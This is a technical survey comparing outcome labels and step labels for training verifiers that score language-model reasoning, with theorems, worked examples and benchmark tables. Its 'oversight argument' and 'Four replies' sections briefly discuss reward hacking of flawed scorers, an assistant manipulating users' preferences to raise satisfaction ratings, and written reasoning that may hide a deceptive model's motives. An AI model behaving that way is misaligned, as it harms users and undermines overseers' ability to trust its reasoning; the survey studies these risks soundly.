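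Even with true step rewards, learning requires at least about C/ε² solutions in the worst case. Using outcome labels instead therefore multiplies the number of solutions needed by at most a polynomial in H, the number of steps. For this reason, Jia and colleagues attribute any practical gap to algorithms rather than missing information. The polynomial factor can still be large, since H³ is 8,000 at 20 steps, but this is an upper limit and not a measured increase.

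*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two kinds of label for solutions with H steps, under a condition called chain non-redundancy. It derives that step labels need fewer examples by a factor of about H/ln H, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step contains the mistake. This factor is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. The result is compatible with the theorem by Jia and colleagues, which sets aside polynomial factors larger than H/ln H. If an example is a whole solution, step labels need fewer solutions but more labels in total. At 20 steps, they need 6.7 times fewer solutions, but each has 20 labels instead of one, so the total is about three times as many labels.

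### Why coverage of steps matters

Simpler analyses use trajectory coverage, which compares how often π and the data produce each complete solution. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the situation after a step does not depend on the earlier choices. The data come from a generator that picks at random, while π always picks the first option. π takes each of its steps twice as often as the generator does, so C = 2. But π always produces the same complete sequence, which the generator produces with probability 1/2²⁰, so the trajectory ratio is about a million. It doubles with every further step.

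Step coverage is enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. The rewards could be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on a later one, and the totals would still match. The proof limits the harm by considering situations that many solutions share. If solutions reached the same situation with different accumulated errors and then continued in the same range of ways, the errors could not all cancel, and some totals would be wrong. A good fit therefore means that the accumulated error at each common situation is nearly the same whatever the route. Situations where this fails must be rare in the data, and π can reach them at most C times as often as the data does.

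This argument is weaker for language models because their situation is the whole text so far, and two different openings never lead to the same text. If the 20-step task were a piece of writing, the situation before the last step would include all 19 earlier choices, and C would also be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage here. The exponential saving returns only if different texts that reach "18 rolls left" count as one situation. Training an OVM relies on similar pooling, but the theorem does not show that a network will do it.

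The other assumptions are also stronger than they look. A final-answer label is a sum of step rewards only in the trivial sense that every step except the last gets 0. Step correctness is not additive, since one wrong step makes a solution fail just as three do. The set of candidates must also contain the true reward function. If the last step gets the whole reward, that function must recognise right answers, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

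### Totals do not fix the score of a partial solution

A further difficulty for guided decoding is that final-answer labels don't determine how the total reward is divided among steps. For a correct three-step solution, the step rewards 0, 0 and 1 add up to the correct total, and so do 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. More generally, let Φ be 0 for the bare question and for finished solutions, and any number for each other partial solution. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ doesn't change the total for a complete solution, because the additions cancel, so the fit is equally good. But it changes the sum of rewards up to an unfinished solution s by Φ(s), which can be any number.

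Theorem 1 therefore supports using outcome labels to judge whole solutions, and hence to train a generator. It does not determine the scores of partial solutions, which a search needs. Copying the final-answer label to every token trains the model to predict the outcome at each one. Other methods define the scores of partial solutions differently, so what a score means depends on the method. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists many such methods, including FreePRM, which derives step labels from the correctness of the final answer.

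### Step scores from the ratio of two models

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), Yuan, Li and colleagues build the split into the form of the reward. They train one language model, π_φ, and keep a reference model, π_ref, frozen. The reward of a complete solution y is

r(y) = β × log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)),

where β is a constant. Training on outcome labels raises this reward for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token.

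Suppose β = 0.05 and the baker's solution has reached "48 − 30 =". The reference model gives "18" a probability of 0.5 and "28" a probability of 0.4, and training has changed these to 0.8 and 0.1. Writing "18" adds 0.05 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.023 to the score, and writing "28" adds 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.069. Adding the terms within a step gives a step score without needing step labels.

Some algebra shows what the running total means. Average e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions of a partial solution s. By the definition of r, each term is π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Weighting it by the reference model's probability for the completion cancels everything that π_ref contributes after s, and the rest adds up to π_φ(s)/π_ref(s). Hence

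score(s) = β × log(average of e^(r(y)/β) over completions by π_ref).

If every right solution to a question had reward a and every wrong one had a lower reward b, the score would be β × log(V × e^(a/β) + (1 − V) × e^(b/β)), where V is the reference model's chance of success from s. This score rises with V, so ranking by either would give the same order. The score of the question alone is always 0, however hard the question is, so these scores can rank solutions to the same question but are not probabilities of success.

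In practice, rewards vary among correct solutions, and the exponential gives much more weight to completions with the highest rewards. At β = 0.05, a completion whose reward is 0.2 higher counts about 55 times as much. A single completion whose reward is too high can therefore raise the score of a poor partial solution.

Yuan and colleagues report that on MATH their scorer beat a strong Math-Shepherd-style baseline with less than 1/38 of the baseline's training data. Adding solutions per question helped more than adding questions, and with a cross-entropy loss, even one solution per question was enough to train a useful scorer. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, which suggests that those labels, also derived from final answers, added little information beyond the outcome labels. This experiment did not test human step labels.

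### The weakest link

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object that summing step scores spreads credit over all steps, and that rollout-based scores for a step depend on what happens after it. They want a score for whether the solution so far contains an error, and they assume that a final answer is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. (This Jia is not the first author of the theorem on totals.)

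Their model predicts a probability of error p_t for the solution up to each step t, and then combines these into a single prediction for the whole solution:

p̂ = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + … + e^(p_T/α)).

The only label is whether the final answer is wrong. A lower temperature α gives the highest probabilities more weight in the combined prediction, p̂. Suppose the three predictions for the baker's solution with the faulty subtraction are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.63, while p̂ is 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 0.2. As α approaches 0, p̂ approaches the maximum, 0.9.

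Using the maximum would match the assumption most closely, but it failed in an early experiment. On wrong solutions, the model's predictions stayed near 0 until the last step and then rose sharply. This is the trivial split again, since the model can predict the outcome from the finished solution and doesn't have to detect the error earlier. The weighted sum discourages this by giving every step some weight.

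Training also treats the weights as constants when it adjusts the predictions. Otherwise, a step with a high early prediction would get more weight and reinforce itself. Removing this precaution lowered the score for finding errors from 64.3 to 62.5.

Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the best possible fit assigns 1 to partial solutions that contain an error and 0 to those that do not. Training with copied labels on the same data leads to a value instead. The difference is possible because, if errors always lead to wrong answers, a single right ending shows that the steps before it were valid. Math-Shepherd's hard labels use the same logic when the number of rollouts is large.

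The proof assumes a limit on how much more often a valid partial solution appears in wrong solutions than in right ones. If the limit is 99 to 1, for example, the generator must succeed at least 1% of the time from every valid partial solution. Valid dead ends, such as 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24, break this condition, and final answers cannot distinguish them from mistakes. Step labels for validity can, but the distinction is of no use to a search.

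The main experiments used Math-Shepherd's 445,000 solutions without their step labels. The table compares four scorers that the researchers trained themselves. F1, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, measures how well a scorer finds the first error in a solution or identifies that there is none. Best-of-N accuracy is an average over three generators and three sample sizes on MATH-500, where majority voting reached 50.2%.

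| Scorer | F1, Llama 3B base | F1, Qwen 7B base | Best-of-N, Qwen 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit process reward | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| Weakest link | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2% |

The weakest-link model came first in all three columns, but with the 7B base it trailed PQM on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. The researchers also chose α using the error positions in one part, MATH, so tuning relied on some step labels. The implicit process reward was better than the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels at finding errors but worse at choosing among finished solutions, where it also did slightly worse than a majority vote. Its reported advantage over Math-Shepherd therefore did not carry over to choosing solutions when both learned from the same ones.

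A second experiment came closer to isolating the value of step labels. The researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and reduced the human step labels to one label per solution, which recorded whether it contained any error. A model trained on these single labels reached an F1 of 64.3 and closely matched one trained on the full step labels. On reasoning problems from 14 subjects, including law and physics, F1 was 46.0 with single labels and 49.5 with step labels. One label per solution was therefore enough for a model to learn most of the ability to locate errors. But these labels are more reliable than labels based on final answers, because a solution that reaches the right answer despite an error still counts as wrong. When the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct", F1 fell only to 62.0.

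All these tests used finished solutions. Nobody used the weakest-link model to steer a search.

### Labels that move towards the outcome

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, question whether a token near the start of a solution should get the full outcome label. They start every solution at 0.5 and move the label towards the outcome in a straight line:

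c_t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the token's position and T is the length of the solution. At 60% of the way through, the label is 0.8 if the solution ends right and 0.2 if it ends wrong.

The ramp adds no information about individual steps, because the label depends only on the outcome and the length. If all completions have length T, the best prediction is 0.5 + (V − 0.5) × t/T, which is the value V shrunk towards 0.5. At any given position, this prediction ranks solutions in the same order as V.

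When solutions differ in length, their ranking can change. Suppose two solutions have both reached token 2,000. The first has a value of 0.70 and will end at token 4,000, and the second has a value of 0.75 and will end at token 8,000. Their best predictions are 0.60 and 0.56, so a search would choose the first, even though it is less likely to succeed. Below a value of one half, the effect reverses, and the label gives long solutions an advantage over short ones.

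The scorer is a small set of extra trained weights added to the generator. To check a partial solution, the software inserts one special token that activates these weights, and the model computes a score from the internal state it has already stored for the text. One check takes about as much computation as generating one token, whereas a separate scorer has to process the text again.

Zhuang and colleagues reached 83.3% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% on AIME 2025 by taking a weighted vote over 128 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B. Plain majority voting reached 75.4% and 66.5%, and the best of five outside reward models on each test reached 78.2% and 66.7%.

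A second procedure tested scores on unfinished solutions. The generator started 128 solutions, and after every 300 tokens the scorer dropped the lower-scoring half, until one remained. This cut the amount of generated text by nearly 90%.

| Scorer, with Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 60.3% | 46.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.5% | 45.7% |
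| One-Token Verification, copied labels | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| One-Token Verification, ramped labels | 67.0% | 49.0% |

Copied and ramped labels did almost equally well in early selection, but in the weighted vote the ramp added 1.9 points on one test and 0.8 on the other. Access to the generator's internal record seems to matter more, because a scorer that trained only a small output layer on the generator's last internal state did consistently worse. The scorer with access to that record had also trained on the generator's own solutions, unlike the outside verifiers. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, Math-Shepherd did better than this scorer at halving on AIME 2024 (58.8% against 55.1%) but worse on AIME 2025 (42.8% against 47.0%).

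### When judging outcomes improves the checking of steps

A scorer can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains such a verifier with a method called TIPS. The verifier reads a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies this reward to the whole response, including the reasoning and step labels, although nobody checks the step labels.

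Fan and colleagues give a bound on how much the thoughts must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thoughts Z carry about the true step labels Y beyond what the verifier's first reading R contained. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the verdict's error rate P_e. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the step labels were known. Accurate verdicts mean the thoughts carry information about the outcome. If the steps largely determine the outcome, most of that information must also be about the steps.

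For example, suppose the outcome is as uncertain as a fair coin toss after the first reading (1 bit), the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thoughts must then carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. The bound weakens if the verifier can predict the outcome from the first reading, if training fails to reduce its errors, or if success depends on more than whether the steps are valid.

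The bound can never exceed 1 bit because the outcome is binary, whereas locating the first error among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. A verifier that wrote only "there is a mistake somewhere" could fully satisfy the bound. The theory therefore shows that the thoughts must be related to validity, but not that they identify the faulty step.

The experiments did find a large improvement in locating errors. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench.

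| Verifier | Labels for training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| Implicit process reward, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcome labels | 45.3 |
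| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |

Before this training, both 4-billion-parameter models were already better at checking steps than the 7-billion-parameter model with human labels. It seems more plausible that the 3,200 yes-or-no labels strengthened an ability from earlier training than that they taught the models the rules of valid reasoning. When the researchers removed the written thoughts and asked only for labels, the starting F1 was 47.5 and training added just 0.7.

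Whether the method works also depends on the model's prior ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at predicting outcomes, but its step-level F1 peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise failed solutions without checking them properly. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks. On tasks for tool-using agents, the average gain in finding the first error was only 2.5 to 5.4 points. A failed search for information may contain no clearly wrong step, so the outcome is less closely tied to the steps.

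TIPS raised the Thinking model's F1 for finding errors by 25 points, but its accuracy at choosing among eight finished solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A majority vote reached 67.8%.

Steering with such a verifier would also take a lot of compute. The Instruct version generated about 1,800 tokens per judgement. A beam search with 20 candidates per round and five rounds would need 100 judgements, or roughly 180,000 tokens, to guide a solution of perhaps a few hundred tokens.

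### Step rewards for a small generator

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, provide evidence for step-level supervision. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

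| Reward in training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |

The process reward contains information that the final answer lacks. For the baker's problem, it would use the intermediate results 48 and 18 from a written solution. It also gives partial credit, which alone could speed up learning. Each GRPO group had five solutions. If the model solves a question one time in ten, all five fail 59% of the time, and an outcome reward then provides no signal. The process reward can still distinguish a solution with two good steps from one with none. The experiment does not show how much of the ten-point gap came from each cause.

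Each figure comes from a single training run, and Palandye and colleagues call the differences indicative. Replacing a tenth of the outcome reward with process reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which they attribute to conflicting signals. Variation between runs could also explain the drop. If so, the ten-point gap is less reliable than it appears.

Training on step rewards alone did not make the reasoning sounder either. On 45 test questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained only on outcome rewards. The process-only model had the lowest validity and the most excess length, although the paper's abstract says that process-only training produces more valid steps and more suitable lengths. The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest validity, at 60%.

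Results like these do not settle which labels suit guided decoding. A new question has no reference solution, so a search could not compute this process reward and would need a trained verifier to approximate it. Groups in which every solution fails also provide little signal for training a generator, but an OVM learns from stored solutions and can compare right and wrong ones across many questions.

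Training and guided decoding also tolerate different scoring errors. Training adds rewards over complete solutions and averages them over many updates, so random errors in step rewards partly cancel. Guided decoding acts on one score per candidate, and each choice is final. However, a generator in training can learn to produce whatever a flawed scorer overrates, as DeepSeek's developers found. In guided decoding the generator stays fixed, so the search can exploit only errors in the scores of the candidates it considers.

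## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Methods that infer step scores from final answers rely on faulty steps leading to wrong answers, but faulty steps sometimes lead to right ones. For example, a generator could answer the baker's question with the single line "12 ÷ 4 = 3 bags". Dividing the rolls on a tray by the number of trays makes no sense here, but the answer is right, so the line gets an outcome label of 1, the same as the sound three-step solution.

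### A false step with a high value

Suppose a generator opens its solution in one of two ways (the numbers are invented):

- "4 + 12 = 48 rolls." This is false, because the generator wrote a plus sign where it needed a times sign. But 48 is the right number, and the later steps use only the number. Of 100 completions, 90 end in 3 bags.
- "Let b be the number of bags, so 6b + 30 = 4 × 12." This is correct, but the generator usually slips when it solves equations. Of 100 completions, 20 end in 3 bags.

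A well-trained OVM scores the false opening at 0.9 and the sound one at 0.2. More training data would make these scores more precise without changing their order. A search for the right answer should keep the false opening, but anyone who uses the scores to judge whether the steps are correct will misjudge both openings.

Hard rollout labels have the same problem. A step counts as correct if any of its completions reaches the right answer. With eight completions, the false opening is labeled wrong once in 100 million times, while the sound equation is labeled wrong 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time.

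A false step can also have a high value for a harmless reason, because the generator may notice the error and replace the faulty part. In its basic form, the weakest-link model of Jia, Fang and colleagues ignores this possibility and treats every continuation of a faulty solution as faulty. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allows for repairs. It tracks the probability g that the current reasoning contains no unresolved error, and each step updates it by

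new g = g × (1 − α) + (1 − g) × β,

where α is the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and β the chance that it repairs faulty reasoning. If g is 0.9 and a doubtful step has α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, g falls to 0.46. If the next step looks like a correction, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, g recovers to 0.87.

Outcome labels alone cannot distinguish a solution that corrected an earlier error from one that reached the right answer by luck. If a solution with an uncorrected error ends in the right answer, its label trains the model to predict that some step corrected the error. The human step labels used to train the model help correct this, and filtering the outcome labels removes many such cases.

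### The first systematic comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. Using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model, it measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. One such solution doubled a daily total because "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the right number.

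The researchers varied the supervision of both the generator and the scorer. One generator learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, so every step was supervised. The other started from five worked examples in its prompt and then trained repeatedly on only its own solutions that reached the right answer.

The ORM was trained on outcome labels for 96 solutions per problem. The step verifier was a copy of the ORM trained further on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, so it used both kinds of label. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by vote. Systems with a scorer weighted the votes by its scores.

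| Generator trained on | Scorer | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | none | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human-written solutions | none | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human-written solutions | step verifier | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Its own solutions, chosen by the ORM | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
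| Human-written solutions, then solutions chosen by the ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then steps chosen by the step verifier | step verifier | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Supervising the generator's steps had little effect on how often its answers were right, but a large effect on how often right answers came with sound reasoning. With an ORM as the scorer, the generators trained with and without step supervision differed by 1.8 points in final-answer error and 8 points in trace error.

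The paper's headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two different systems. The 14.0% comes from an earlier system, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model with prompting alone. The system that reached 3.4% had learned from human-written solutions, but its scorer was trained only on outcome labels, so the fall is not the effect of step labels.

The lowest trace error rates are also too close to rank. Each is based on 200 solutions, so a rate of 4% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The raters also disagreed. The 3.4% rate would be 0.0% if only errors found by both raters counted, and 6.8% if errors found by either rater counted.

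### Why an outcome-trained scorer partly checks steps

Uesato's group found that, across all steps in a set of 162 solutions, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it had trained on.

Part of this difference would appear even if the ORM were an ideal value model, because a sound early step in a solution that later fails has an outcome label of 0, and a good value model should often disagree with that label. But the ORM also agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels at the last step, where the two differ only for right answers with faulty reasoning. Its scores at that step therefore leaned towards reflecting whether the reasoning was sound.

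The researchers suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the ORM than working out the answer. A line like "12 ÷ 4 = 3 bags" divides two numbers that happen to be available. That approach fails on most other questions, so a scorer that has not worked out the answer still has reason to give the line a low score. If this explanation is right, a scorer strong enough to solve the problem may rely less on the steps.

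This would also explain why selecting training solutions with the ORM worked better than selecting them with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Training a generator on every solution with a right answer includes those that reached it through faulty reasoning. Selecting solutions with the ORM instead reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because faulty steps seldom help in mathematics but can help elsewhere. For example, an assistant may earn higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

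An early form of guided decoding chose the best-scored step each time instead of the best finished solution. This raised final-answer error by about 1 point with the step verifier and 3 points with the outcome reward model (ORM). The lead author inspected the failures and found that the candidate steps often all contained the same mistake. These runs were preliminary, but they suggest that guided decoding needs a generator that produces sufficiently varied steps.

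### Shortcuts in the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the OVM may have benefited from accepting faulty reasoning. When Yu and colleagues used their scorers to choose among finished solutions, the OVM beat both step verifiers. They inspected the solutions and found some with wrong intermediate steps but right final answers, which the OVM accepted and the step verifiers rejected.

A solution with a false step can still pass because the program checks only the final equation, which must equal 24 and use each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a generator could write the false step "13 − 9 = 5" and then finish with the correct equation "(10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24".

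Yu's group does not count the right answers reached by wrong reasoning, so how much they contribute to the OVM's lead is unknown. With 20 solutions to choose from, the lead was no larger than the variation between runs, but with 100 it was 2 points and more consistent. The researchers suggest that shortcuts may also explain why the OVM overtook the step verifiers on GSM8K with 100 solutions, though errors in GPT-4's step labels could have contributed.

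The shortcut doesn't hurt a player of the game, because anyone can check the final equation. But in a word problem, a reader can't tell from "3 bags" alone whether the answer is right.

### How common lucky answers are

Lucky answers make up a larger share of right answers when problems are hard. Suppose a generator reasons soundly with probability s, which always gives the right answer, and otherwise reaches it by luck with probability g. The share of right answers with unsound reasoning is then

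(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

At g = 0.1, this is 2% for a generator that reasons soundly 80% of the time and 47% for one that reasons soundly 10% of the time.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked 3,400 solutions by 12 open models and marked the first wrong step in each, or found none. Among solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it was 32.2% and 51.8%.

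The experts also counted missing justifications as errors, so some of these answers may have come from the right idea with an incomplete argument rather than from luck. Even so, the trend with difficulty means that on hard problems, many of the positive outcome labels used to train an OVM belong to flawed solutions.

### Finding the first wrong step

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares step verifiers trained on different labels by their F1 on ProcessBench, the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. This Zhang, of Alibaba's Qwen team, is not the first author of *Linking Process to Outcome*. The last column gives average accuracy over seven test sets when each verifier chose among eight finished solutions.

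| Source of step labels | Training solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

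The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because only the labels differ. Rollout labels were better on GSM8K and much worse on olympiad problems. Human labels gave the best average with the fewest solutions. In the best-of-8 test, the verifier with rollout labels on the Qwen data came first, but all four verifiers scored within 1.6 points of one another and below majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

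The rollout-trained verifier often rejected sound work, as in the example of the sound equation. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the verifier trained on a judging model's labels accepted 97.1%. If the generator has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer from a sound step, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data made the opposite mistake on the same problems, accepting 93.8% of sound solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors.

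A further test used only flawed solutions with right answers. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for one built on the same base model with human labels. Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier only on solutions where the rollouts and a judging model identified the same first error. It located the error in 53.9% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and its F1 on the whole benchmark was 73.5.

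Two of the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter models give the clearest sign that choosing answers and checking reasoning are separate skills. Their ORM and step verifier scored nearly the same in the best-of-8 test, at 68.9% and 69.3%, but on ProcessBench the ORM's F1 was only 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the step verifier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy.

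However, a verifier's ability to recognize valid reasoning need not come from its labels. Much of the error-finding skill of Fan and colleagues' outcome-trained verifier probably came from its base model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step verifier without any labels, by distilling a language model's ability to judge where the first error lies. Lucky solutions limit what outcome labels can add, but a scorer may already be able to detect some of these solutions.

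Newer benchmarks test whether these skills carry over to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic and records the type of each error and the reason for it. *GPRM* (2026) uses ProcessBench and a benchmark of agents' work. On the latter, a verifier has to find the earliest critical error and, in a harder version, the part of the agent responsible.

### The oversight argument

Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision is safer as well as more accurate. It rewards reasoning that people have read and approved, which should make a model's work easier to follow. Outcomes are only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model may learn to produce rewarded outcomes without behaving well. In their mathematics tests, the verifier trained on step labels also selected better solutions, so they argue that the safer method need not reduce performance.

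Uesato's group give the example of an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If training rewards overall satisfaction, the assistant can get more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, an action gets no extra reward for changing users' preferences later, so training does not favour such actions. Developers could keep outcome rewards and penalise manipulation, but only when they can detect it.

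Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, apply a similar argument to the overseer. A judge who rejects a bad solution without finding the real flaw may also be right for the wrong reason, and may misjudge a harder case. Their datasets therefore include expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution, in fields including medicine, science and coding. They consider it an open question whether verifiers trained on mathematical steps can find errors in such fields.

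### Four replies

Step labels can be wrong too, especially on solutions with right answers, where they matter most. Uesato's raters agreed well on where solutions with wrong answers first went wrong. For solutions with right answers, their agreement on whether the reasoning was sound was only 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts who labelled ProcessBench had reference solutions but still could not reach the required agreement on about 30% of the solutions. Using a model as the judge avoids the labour but, as *LSR-Ben* points out, introduces the model's own errors and biases.

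Labeling steps also requires someone who understands them. Uesato and colleagues mention computer chip design, where a program can improve layouts by measuring power use and area. Judging each design choice would take detailed expert knowledge, and the expert might mark down a good but unfamiliar choice.

The second reply is that a generator can also learn to exploit a step verifier, as DeepSeek's developers found. Step verifiers have many weaknesses to exploit, since most of PRM800K consists of wrong solutions that had earned high scores from the verifier Lightman's group had at the time. When Uesato's group trained a generator on steps their verifier had chosen, the generator's trace error stayed low, at 3.8%, but this was a single test on school mathematics.

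The third reply is that written steps may not show how a model reached its answer. Uesato's group notes that most of the computation happens inside the network. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can leave out influences from the prompt. A sound argument still supports its conclusion, even if the model reached that conclusion another way. But if a model might deceive, approving every step it writes does not reveal its motives.

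The fourth reply applies only to guided decoding, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Even if an OVM gives high scores to shortcuts that happen to reach the right answer, the generator does not learn to take them, so the argument about training incentives does not apply directly.

Selection can still change the output a great deal. If the generator writes a certain step with probability p, the step appears among K candidates with probability at most Kp, so a search that keeps one partial solution can make that step up to K times as likely in each round. With 20 candidates and five rounds, a whole solution can become up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely. With two candidates and four rounds, the limit is 16 times. This reply also fails once developers train the generator on the guided solutions, as Uesato's group and Liu's group did.

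### When a right answer is enough

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete test of the result exists, and step supervision elsewhere. Such a test exists for equations in the Game of 24, and for programs whose tests cover everything that matters. In these tasks, a false step during the search doesn't harm the user if the final result passes the test.

A right answer is not enough when the reasoning is part of the product, as in a lesson or a written proof. A pupil who learns that 12 ÷ 4 gives the number of bags will get the next problem wrong. A right answer is also not enough when the user needs the reasoning to decide whether to believe it. Uesato's group give the example of a factual question, where a correct answer is of little use to a reader who cannot see its sources.

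Most people who put a mathematics question to a model do not already know the answer, so it is useful to detect when the model is likely to be wrong. Sound reasoning may make this easier. In Uesato's experiment, the systems declined to answer the 30% of questions on which their chosen solution scored lowest. This cut the final-answer error about fivefold for the generator that had imitated human solutions, but only about threefold for the one trained on its own right answers. The researchers suggest that a scorer can estimate its confidence better when right answers usually come with right steps, but they did not test this.
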